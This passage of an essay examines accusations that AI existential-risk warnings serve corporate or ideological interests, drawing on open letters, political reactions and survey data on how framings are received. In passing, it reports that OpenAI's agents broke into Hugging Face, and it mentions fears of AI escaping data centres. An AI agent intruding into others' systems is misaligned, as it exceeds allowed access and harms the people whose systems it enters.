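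Gebru and Torres gave the accusation a historical basis in a 2024 paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (DAIR, *TESCREAL*). The first four are, roughly, hopes that technology will transform human beings and carry them or their successors into space. Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarises the argument that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, that the other ideologies have close ties to it, and that many of their followers still share the eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ. Billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. Gebru and Torres conclude in their abstract (DAIR, *The TESCREAL Bundle*) that AI developers use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" "to evade accountability". They concede that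 not everybody who wants to build AGI holds these views.

The journalist Karen Hao, who spent three days inside OpenAI in 2019 and later wrote *Empire of AI*, compares AI companies to empires. Australian Book Review's *AI will kill us/save us* (2025) reviewed her book together with Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con*. Hao told Tech Policy Press that the French Empire had justified its plunder by claiming to be better than the British, and that each AI company now claims that it alone can bring people to heaven rather than hell. In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), she described Musk's data centre in Memphis, where about 35 unlicensed gas turbines polluted the air of a community that had long lacked clean air. She also said that people in the industry who expect utopia from AI and those who expect extinction both conclude that they should control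 the technology themselves.

This describes some founders well, but not Yudkowsky and Soares, who want nobody to build a superintelligence.

### Motives and truth

The critics combine three claims: rich technologists hold the worry, the worry benefits them, and it is mistaken. Researchers can check who holds it by surveying people and tracing donations, and who benefits by looking at laws, sales and share prices. They would have to study AI systems to check the third claim, because the answers to the first two don't show whether an AI system might kill everyone.

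A roofer who knocks on your door to say that your roof is about to collapse will profit if you believe him. That is a good reason to get a second opinion, preferably from someone who doesn't repair roofs, but it doesn't show that the roof is sound.

A company's motive to exaggerate a danger can make its warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger any less likely than it seemed before. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that some danger is real. If a company would issue a warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, its warning should raise your estimate to about 14%. If the company would issue a warning 90% of the time either way, because warnings are good for business, your estimate should stay at 5%.

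Price gives similar advice to people who have to act on warnings. He says they should filter out any attack on the character or motives of the person warning them "unless it bears on the credibility of the advice". The exception matters for AI because much of the evidence comes from tests that companies run on their own systems. An outsider who can't repeat a test has to trust the company, so the company's motives are relevant.

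Motives also affect which problems people hear about. The roofer won't mention the damp in your cellar, so if he decides what to repair, you may end up with a good roof and rotten floors. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues make this kind of objection to effective altruists, who they say are often uncritical of existing political and economic institutions. Jecker and colleagues want AI ethics to start with the power of the largest companies and the people those companies have harmed. That demand is reasonable even if AI could cause extinction.

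Similarly, a virus would be no less deadly if the person warning about it had learned from eugenicists. But Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk also counts the loss of a posthuman future as a catastrophe, so somebody has to decide which futures are worth having. People whose grandparents were sterilised to improve the human stock have good reason to ask who will decide. This part of the accusation hardly applies to someone who is simply afraid of dying in a pandemic, because her fear doesn't depend on any theory of human improvement.

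### Who is worried

The billionaires whom Gebru and Torres connect with the bundle include Tallinn and Moskovitz, who fund work on existential risk, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who campaigns for faster AI development and ridicules fears of extinction. Torres has argued that effective altruists and people who want to speed up AI development have more or less identical visions of the future. That may be fair about the distant future, but the two groups want opposite laws in the near term.

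In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published in October 2026, Alexander argues that people outside AI companies are just as worried as people inside them. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

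Alexander also cites people who lost money by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions in shares when he left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it was "gambling with our lives". Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to warn the public. He shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. LeCun, who isn't worried about existential risk, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

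Anyone who dismisses warnings from people with money at stake must also dismiss some reassurances. Jensen Huang, for example, rejects a broad slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*, and his company, Nvidia, sells the chips on which most AI runs.

The Stochastic Parrots statement called academics in the field "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley", so critics would not accept the conference speakers in the survey as independent. The survey also shows only that concern extends well beyond company boardrooms, not that it is common among people who clean offices or drive taxis. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists treat AI insiders as the natural experts on what AI will do to society. An engineer may know a great deal about how a model behaves without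 knowing much about how governments or hospitals would respond, and an estimate of the chance of extinction depends on both.

### Whether the warnings suit the companies

Besides distraction, Alexander considers two ways in which companies might profit from talk of extinction. One is hype, since a product capable of killing everyone would presumably also be capable of routine business tasks. The other is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it. If the law required a safety audit costing $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend a thousandth of its revenue on the audit, while a rival with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The investor Steve Eisman, also quoted by Asianet Newsable, thinks AI companies are "trying to manufacture a crisis" to bring about such rules, because nothing else protects them from competitors.

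Hao's account of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gives the suspicion some support. She says that when senators asked him in 2023 about jobs, copyright and the environment, he told them to worry about future AI systems escaping from data centres. She exaggerates when she says that all the senators then turned to future regulation, because bills on deepfakes and workers' rights followed within months. In 2025, with Donald Trump in office, Altman returned to the Senate and asked for a "light-touch approach" so that the United States could beat China. If a company's warnings change with what it wants from the government, nobody should rely on them. But Altman's shift also shows that frightening people isn't always good for business.

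The open letters that company leaders have signed are more telling. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records who signed the first three, and the *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) website lists leading signatories of the last:

| Letter | What it asked for | Leaders of AI companies who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | Only Musk |
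| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | More attention to the risk of extinction, but no restrictions | Leaders of all the major companies |
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | Restrictions on developing superintelligence | None by the end of that month |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | American support for an international effort to create ways of slowing automated AI development | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI |

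Until 2026, company leaders readily signed letters that required nothing of them but mostly didn't sign letters calling for them to stop. This fits the accusation, though a leader could also have refused because he thought a particular restriction was unwise.

*Pacing the Frontier* falls in between. It launched with 1,134 signatures from company employees and later passed 1,300, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the letter but pointed out that it asks for a means of slowing down later and doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. A company could therefore endorse it without losing customers.

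The timing is another clue. Fortune (2026) reports that the American government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of another. A company under such restrictions might well prefer an international system that also binds its competitors. The software developer Simon Willison describes a related dispute that summer, in which Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", the practice of training a rival model on the outputs of an existing one. Anthropic mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons, and said it had never advocated a ban on models that anyone can download. But distillation also lets competitors copy Anthropic's work cheaply, so a crackdown would protect its revenue as well as the public.

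Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and international cooperation. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google's parent company supported him. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted soon afterwards that none of the companies had yet named a model it would delay under the proposal. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models that month. If they thought development was dangerously fast, they could have delayed their own releases without asking a government.

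The AI laboratories have a partial excuse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no laboratory believes it can slow down alone. If Anthropic waits six months and OpenAI doesn't, Anthropic loses customers and the world is hardly any safer. If a rule makes both of them wait, neither falls behind the other. So a company could easily ask the government for such a rule out of either fear or greed.

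Sacrifices that a company makes without being required to are better evidence. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Both companies lost valuable time in the race. But the pauses also followed embarrassing incidents, after which any sensible company would have wanted to look careful.

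Meanwhile, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. This raises a fair question about how people who fear that their product could kill everybody can invite strangers to invest in it, but it also counts against the theory of hype. According to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*, the call for a slowdown led many investors to sell, and share prices fell. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares yet, but they are unlikely to have planned to upset the market just before joining it.

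Alexander also shows that Amodei did not invent his fears to sell a product. Amodei was debating the danger from superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017 he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed that OpenAI help build a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. Brockman's questions make it hard to believe that OpenAI devised talk of cooperation to make a profit, though they also support the critics' view of what drives the race.

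Alexander goes too far when he calls all the stories about corporate motives "clearly false". He has good evidence that many of the fears are sincere, but a sincere person can still favour the safety rule that hurts his rivals most. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, Sara Hooker, a co-founder of the AI company Adaption, warns that a slowdown agreed among large companies would let them set the pace for everyone else and decide who gets access. She also thinks extinction isn't a credible risk, but people who disagree could still share her worry about the large companies' power.

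### How the politics changed

The attacks Alexander hoped to forestall in 2022 came mostly from the left. The American right has since made a version of the accusation too.

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. That spring the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate later removed the ban. When AI companies asked for regulation in September 2026, Vance said their request felt "a little bit weird" and reminded him of a Trojan horse. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* reports that he acknowledged that AI carries risks and did not explain what he thought the companies wanted.

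The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* reports that President Trump was blunter, calling worries about AI "a hoax" and writing that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. Phoenix News (凤凰网, 2026), in a report on Vance's "Trojan horse" remark, adds that Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings, and that Democrats were using his resistance to regulation against him in the midterm campaign. China called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

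The left also kept making its version of the accusation. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that presenting people with a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages them to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) describes a 1 October interview in which Gebru called the companies' behaviour "a ploy for regulatory capture".

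Gebru and Vance both suspect the companies of seeking rules for their own benefit, but she wants tighter control of them and he wants America to stay ahead of China. Because people can use the same suspicion to support opposite policies, it doesn't help a voter choose between them. For the same reason, "politically suspect" is a poor description of the worry itself. In September 2026 an American who said that AI might kill everyone was contradicting a Republican president and could find Democrats campaigning for regulation, yet she might still read in a left-wing magazine that she was helping billionaires.

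### Who would die, and who should decide

When accused of ignoring class and empire, defenders again reply that poor people would die too. Poor people would often be the least protected. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a Covid vaccine, while most people in rich countries had. In a worse pandemic, a garment worker in Dhaka would probably wait longer for a vaccine than the executives who had warned about it.

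This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only the rich have something to lose. It is strongest for disasters that leave survivors, since wealth offers less protection in a catastrophe that kills everybody. But it doesn't meet the demand in the Stochastic Parrots statement that the people most affected should have a say. If the garment worker's life is at stake, there is one more reason to ask her what risks she will accept. Neither *Pacing the Frontier*, which represents company employees, nor Amodei's essay gives her a way to reply.

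A programme could address the complaint by putting workers and people from poorer countries on the bodies that set safety rules, and by counting the harm AI development does to places like Memphis. These changes might slow decisions down, but they wouldn't require anyone to stop working on extinction risk.

The two camps already share some demands. The pause letter said that unelected technology leaders must not decide these matters alone, and Gebru, Bender and their colleagues agreed in their statement. The letter also called for liability for harm caused by AI, and the statement called for companies to answer for what their products do. Even so, no formal alliance seems to have come out of the warnings of 2026, and Gebru and Bender were still attacking how the companies framed the debate.

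One real disagreement is about when the law should act. Gebru wants existing laws to hold companies liable for the harm they do. That would help a man arrested because of faulty software and give a company good reason to keep its agents from breaking into other people's computers. But a court can award damages only if somebody survives to sue. People who fear extinction therefore want inspections and limits before a system is finished, which are the rules large companies have the best chance of shaping.

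## Testing whether the words "existential risk" turn the criticism away

Some of the people who warned about AI in 2026 focused on the danger to people alive now, much as Alexander had recommended four years earlier. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, for example, he said the company was gambling with "our lives". Critics on the left and the right attacked such warnings anyway, so leaving out future generations doesn't stop every attack, but it might stop some or make them milder.

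The words "existential risk" could turn the criticism away in three ways. A woman who hears that a pandemic may kill her is a possible victim, so she has less reason to think the speaker has forgotten people like her. She also doesn't have to accept that people born in a thousand years matter as much as her neighbours. And if she still objects, she will probably say the danger is exaggerated, which starts an argument about probability rather than empathy.

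Each of these has a limit. A mother in Malawi could be a victim of the pandemic, but malaria is already killing children in her village. A listener who never hears about future people can still think the speaker puts a remote danger ahead of a sick child. And an argument about probability soon becomes one about priorities, because someone who thinks the chance of disaster is one in a billion will ask why anyone is spending money on it.

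Researchers could test whether the wording works by writing two appeals for the same pandemic project, one that mentions only people alive today and one on behalf of future generations. They would show each participant one appeal and ask how much the speaker seemed to care about the poor. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The nearest evidence comes from studies that asked people how much they liked various words and descriptions.

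### Which words people like

Effective altruists had argued for years about what to call their work, with almost no data. In November 2024 Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies on the question. In one, about 2,100 American adults rated items such as "longtermism", "existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". A third saw only the terms, a third saw only descriptions, and the rest saw both.

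Longtermism did badly in all three groups, while global catastrophic risk reduction did fairly well in all of them. Respondents also named longtermism most often as their least favourite item and least often as their favourite. When Americans saw only the terms, they preferred "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism", which supports the swap Alexander proposed.

In another study, about 1,200 British adults rated several ideas and causes, each with a name and a description:

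| Item | Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Estimated share who would rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Longtermism had the lowest rating and effective giving the second lowest, but Rethink Priorities estimates that around 70% of people would still choose effective giving over longtermism if they had to pick one. The average British respondent nevertheless rated longtermism slightly above 4, the neutral point on the scale.

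These results support Alexander's advice about the label. It is less clear that the focus on future generations put people off. In the American study, Rethink Priorities described longtermism as a view about influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", and catastrophic risk reduction with a list of familiar dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The list might well be more popular than an abstract view even if both were about people not yet born. Rethink Priorities makes this point too, and adds that people may dislike an "ism" because it sounds like an ideology. None of the descriptions in the American studies told respondents that they themselves might die, so the most striking part of Alexander's wording remains untested.

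The word "existential" may be part of the problem too. Americans rated the term "existential security" well below "global catastrophic risk reduction". In an earlier Rethink Priorities test, which MacAskill mentioned in a comment on *“Long-termism” vs. “existential risk”*, "existential risk" also did a fair amount worse than "global catastrophic risk". A speaker who only wanted a popular label would choose "global catastrophic risk", but the two phrases don't mean the same thing. Someone who works on refuges for the last survivors would mislead people by describing that work as preventing global catastrophes.

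The remaining pilot study tested the effect of mentioning extinction in the description of a cause. About 1,400 American adults read short descriptions of eight causes and rated how much they would like a movement that promoted giving resources to each. For AI, half read about keeping it safe "through research and regulation", while the others read about preventing threats from AI that "could threaten the extinction of humanity".

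Rethink Priorities had written one version of each description to be more controversial, and people generally liked that version less. The gap was large for factory farming and for the welfare of AI systems that might be conscious. There was no gap for pandemics, even though the controversial version mentioned "the destruction of humanity". Covid may have made such language seem less alarmist. Rethink Priorities doesn't list AI among the causes with a large gap or among those with none. Nothing in the study suggests that mentioning extinction makes people like work on AI more. The two descriptions of AI also differ in several ways, so a respondent who preferred the first may have liked the word "regulation".

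All eight causes appealed most to Democrats and least to Republicans, with the widest gap for climate change. This is a little surprising, because most of the critics Alexander had in mind were on the left. The pattern isn't a reaction to talk of extinction, because it appeared for every cause. Greater doubt about the danger doesn't seem to explain the causes' lower appeal to Republicans either. Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reports that 78% of Republican voters and 75% of Democrats thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

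More importantly, people can like a cause without thinking that its supporters care about others. Someone might like "AI safety" because he is frightened for his children, and still think the people who work on it are indifferent to the poor. Someone else might find longtermism far-fetched but consider its supporters unusually generous.

Rethink Priorities asked readers not to draw strong conclusions until it had run larger studies with more descriptions. Respondents also rated several descriptions side by side, whereas someone in conversation would usually hear only one. But guesses can't replace a better study, because when Rethink Priorities set up prediction markets for people to bet on six of the comparisons, the markets got four wrong.

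### A warning that left out future generations

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk. The signatories, who included Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Hassabis, declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to society such as pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). They did not mention future generations, which makes the statement a good test of Alexander's advice, although there was no longtermist version to compare it with.

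The statement is only 22 words long. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, explained in The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* that a long list of proposals "dilutes the message". He wanted signatures from experts who disagreed about the particular risks and what to do about them. This approach at least got attention. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reported that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully" at it.

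The criticism began the same day. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They pointed out that the world was still in a pandemic and that Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They asked why anyone should focus on extinction when the statement's introduction mentioned other serious risks from AI. They also thought the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, not from the technology itself.

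Lazar and colleagues were therefore making the accusations about priorities and politics. They didn't need to attack anyone's views about the unborn, since someone who thinks the living come first can still ask which danger to them is most urgent. *Nature*'s editors complained about distraction a few weeks later. Lajoie and Sridhar also argued, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, that making extinction a global priority was likely to be a distraction.

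Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once. In its newsletter, the Center added that governing AI would mean dealing with a range of problems, and that it hoped to build a broad coalition to do so. This is a better answer to the critics than leaving out future generations, but people will believe it only if the coalition acts on the other problems.

Some critics did respond as Alexander had hoped. *Existential Risk?*, a letter published about a week after the statement, expressed respect for some of the signatories but asked for a conversation about "realistic risks". This is a dispute about how likely the danger is, which a signatory could try to settle with evidence.

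Members of the public raised both kinds of objection. Elsey and Moss polled 2,503 American adults in the first days of June for *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023). They found that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Researchers then asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers, and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives the results, in which one comment could count under several headings:

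| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

About 44% doubted that AI would cause extinction or that it was a threat yet, counting the few people who gave both reasons only once. These are mostly the objections that Alexander wanted to discuss. One respondent concluded that the danger was a long way off because Siri couldn't reliably transcribe a text message.

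But the most common single reason, given by about 123 people (11% of the whole sample), was that other problems matter more. Many of them said that pandemics or nuclear war were worse, which is unsurprising because the statement compares AI to both. Others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. One wanted resources moved from AI to "climate change and social movements". In the younger half of the group, 43% said that other problems mattered more, compared with 28% in the older half. If the thought of dying were enough to stop people from raising this objection, we might expect younger people to raise it less often, since they have more years to lose.

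None of the headings in the table is about coldness, and none of the comments that Rethink Priorities published calls the signatories heartless. This gives Alexander some support on the accusation about character. That support is weak because the researchers asked people why they disagreed with the statement, not what they thought of its signatories. The sample was also not representative of the country, and people don't always know the real reasons for their opinions. We also can't tell whether a statement about future generations would have made anyone angrier.

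### Different audiences and different goals

MacAskill answered Alexander in a comment around the time his own book came out. He thought that both "longtermism" and "existential risk" deserved to spread, and that the better choice would depend on the audience. Even the audiences of two similar podcasts might prefer different messages. Small changes in wording can also matter a great deal. Changing "We care about future generations" to "We care about the unborn" makes a harmless-sounding statement sound like an anti-abortion slogan.

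MacAskill also cited the three messages that had done best in Rethink Priorities' earlier tests. One called for preparation against pandemics and other threats to "humanity's long-term future". Another warned that your children or grandchildren might well face a disaster, and the third asked for a good future for "our children's children" and their children. He took the success of these messages as a sign that longtermism might be at least as appealing as existential risk. A reader replied that the first two were mainly about danger. The messages also seem to be a compromise between the two outlooks, since a listener's grandchildren belong to the future but aren't strangers.

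Other readers gave more reasons to expect mixed reactions. A psychology professor agreed that talk of existential risk was more vivid, but thought it could cause burnout and fatalism in people who already took the danger seriously. He added that devout Christians who expect an eternal afterlife may find the end of the world less frightening. Someone who often talks to newcomers found it much easier to interest them in future generations than to persuade them that AI might kill them personally.

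MacAskill was particularly worried about how people would react to AI. He wrote that many people hated the whole idea of AI risk and considered it a "tech bro issue" or the belief of a doomsday cult. He thought that most specialists expected most existential risk to come from AI, so a speaker who switched to the phrase "existential risk" might still face complaints about Silicon Valley, even after avoiding those about the unborn. Two years later, British respondents rated AI safety highest. But they were rating an effort to make AI safe, and someone can support that effort while distrusting an executive who says his product may kill everybody.

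MacAskill also argued that people should promote their goals, or weaker versions of them, instead of the means they currently favour. Suppose a campaigner who wants to spare animals persuades a friend to eat less meat for his health. The friend may replace beef with chicken, which could make more animals suffer, because one cow provides as much meat as many chickens. Similarly, someone who works on AI safety only because she fears for her own life may leave if AI progress slows, even if her help is still needed for the sake of the far future.

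This is a good reason for longtermists to talk about the far future, but not for someone like Nanda, who puts people alive now first. If the danger to those people faded, he would be right to work on something else.

### Appealing to fear when accused of lacking empathy

One reader of Alexander's post accepted that "fear mongering will always trump empathy mongering" as a way of getting people to care, but wanted people to work against existential risk for the sake of others. If humanity survives, the reader argued, it will still have to decide how to treat outsiders and other creatures, and people who had acted only to save themselves might decide badly. The reader conceded that thinking about extinction might widen people's concern anyway.

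As the objection points out, Alexander's advice doesn't answer a critic who says that you don't care enough about other people. Telling him "this could kill you" gives him a reason to worry about himself. He may well stop criticising without learning whether you care.

Fear for oneself is also a poor reason to devote a career to the problem. A researcher who lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, but raises her own chance of survival by only one in a million. If she knows 500 people, she saves an expected one two-thousandth of a life among them. Buying a smoke alarm would do more for her own safety. Anyone who takes the job for good reasons must therefore care about many strangers, and Alexander's phrase "you and everyone you know" excludes nearly all of them.

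Voters are in a different position because they share the cost of a programme that, on Shulman and Thornley's figures, is worth the money to them. They can support it out of self-interest, and a minister who tells them it may save their lives is describing what their taxes buy. Alexander's wording therefore suits public policy better than it suits an appeal for donations or careers.

### Whether the wording is marketing

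Torres made a more hostile objection in Salon's *Selling “longtermism”* (2022), arguing that longtermists choose their words the way a company manages its brand. Torres's main example was that MacAskill switched to the weaker definition of longtermism because more people would find it attractive. According to Torres, MacAskill had called the strong version "probably right" but thought that people acting on the weaker one would achieve most of what longtermists wanted.

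Torres also noticed that MacAskill's book has little about digital people, conscious beings who would live inside computer simulations. One estimate that Greaves and MacAskill used is that our galaxy could contain 10^45 of them. MacAskill said he had wanted to discuss the subject but ran out of space. Torres guessed that MacAskill thought it would sound too strange.

Torres was attacking how longtermists presented "longtermism", not the phrase "existential risk". But the charge fits Alexander's post at least as well, since he was openly discussing which words to use in "branding situations". Moving the argument to probability doesn't remove the suspicion either. Torres wrote that Ord had more or less pulled his one-in-six estimate "out of a hat". In Torres's view, Ord chose the odds of Russian roulette because they were easy to remember and alarming enough to attract money, but not so high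 that people would give up hope.

Torres has no evidence that Ord chose the number for this reason. Most of it comes from Ord's separate estimates for AI and engineered pandemics. But Torres is right that listeners can't easily check such a figure, and people who suspect a speaker's motives will suspect her numbers too. For comparison, Torres quotes the futurist Bruce Tonn, who thought the chance of human extinction might be one in tens of millions or lower, which would be too low for the case based on people alive today to work.

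Some effective altruists had similar worries. The forum post *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* described organisations that had begun to talk about global catastrophic risks (GCRs) instead of longtermism. Its writer guessed that they did this almost entirely for public relations, and thought it was probably wrong to give people one reason to do something when you secretly want them to do it for another.

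A reader who worked on AI safety but was not a longtermist replied that the new language was not a disguise, since it described what people like them actually believed, and that it made them feel welcome. A researcher at Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, said the organization had renamed one of its cause areas so that donors with different values could support that area. But another reader thought Nanda and Alexander had encouraged people to be "very misleading". A speaker who warns that you may die, but takes seriously only the disasters that kill everybody, is not really worried about your death.

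You can check for this by asking the speaker about a plague that would kill 99% of humanity and leave enough survivors to rebuild. If she would pay only a small fraction as much to prevent the plague as to prevent extinction, she is mainly worried about the generations after the survivors, and has given her listeners the wrong reason for her concern.

Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, thought honesty could be a reason to change the wording. She led Open Philanthropy's work on expanding the longtermist part of effective altruism, and she found it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to the general philosophy while expecting them to end up working on existential risk. Many of her colleagues were worried about dangers that could arrive soon. She suggested telling people plainly that "you and your loved ones might literally die" because a small group of people was being very reckless with technology.

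Zabel's version answers the political accusation better than Alexander's, because she blames the people who build the technology. Gebru would probably agree with Zabel about who is to blame. But Zabel admitted that she knew relatively few people who had started working full-time on AI or biosecurity because of the existential-risk message alone.

Longtermists who say openly what moves them, as Alexander advised philosophers to do, mostly escape the charge of dishonesty, but they lose the protection he hoped for. A longtermist can begin with the danger to people alive today if she thinks it matters too. Once somebody asks whether it is her main reason, though, she has to bring up future generations, and the critic can make the complaint she had avoided. Nanda could answer the same question without mentioning future generations. The existential-risk framing therefore protects people whose main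 concern is the danger to people alive today much better than it protects people who merely find the framing useful.

### One appeal in three versions

Suppose the nurse in Leeds asks her colleagues to help pay for a project that tests sewage for new germs. She could ask on behalf of future generations:

> If an engineered pandemic wipes us out, thousands of generations will never be born. A small gift now could help them all.

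She could talk about the people in the room:

> An engineered pandemic could kill you, me and everyone on this ward in the next twenty years. This would give us an early warning.

Or she could ask them to help with present suffering as well:

> I give £50 a month for malaria nets and I'm going to keep doing that. I'd like us to give something extra for this. It would pick up ordinary outbreaks, and a really bad one would reach Malawi as well as Leeds.

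| Accusation | Future generations | You may die | Present aid and prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't care about people suffering now | Invites it | Answers part of it, because she wants to save living people | Answers it, if she really gives the £50 |
| She ranks them too low | Invites it | Leaves it standing | Answers part of it, but a colleague can ask why the extra money shouldn't buy nets |
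| She takes money away from them | Leaves it standing | Leaves it standing | Answers it for her own donations, though her colleagues may still cut theirs |
| Her cause suits the powerful | Leaves it standing, and may invite it from people who have read Torres | Leaves it standing | Leaves it standing |

The warning that they may die probably gets the most attention of the three. It may also prompt the nurse's colleagues to ask how likely the pandemic is, so she should have an answer ready. If she doesn't, they may decide that she is trying to scare them.

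To answer the political accusation, she would have to add facts about the project, such as who runs it, who owns the data, and whether a clinic in Malawi would get the warning as soon as a hospital in Leeds. If the warning would go only to rich countries, the complaint would be fair however she worded her answer.

The last version is less urgent than the warning about dying, and it requires more money. It is still the best reply to the friend who said she had stopped caring about the poor, because he can check whether it is true. It isn't true now, because she moved her donations from malaria to pandemics. She would have to start giving to malaria charities again before she could honestly say it.
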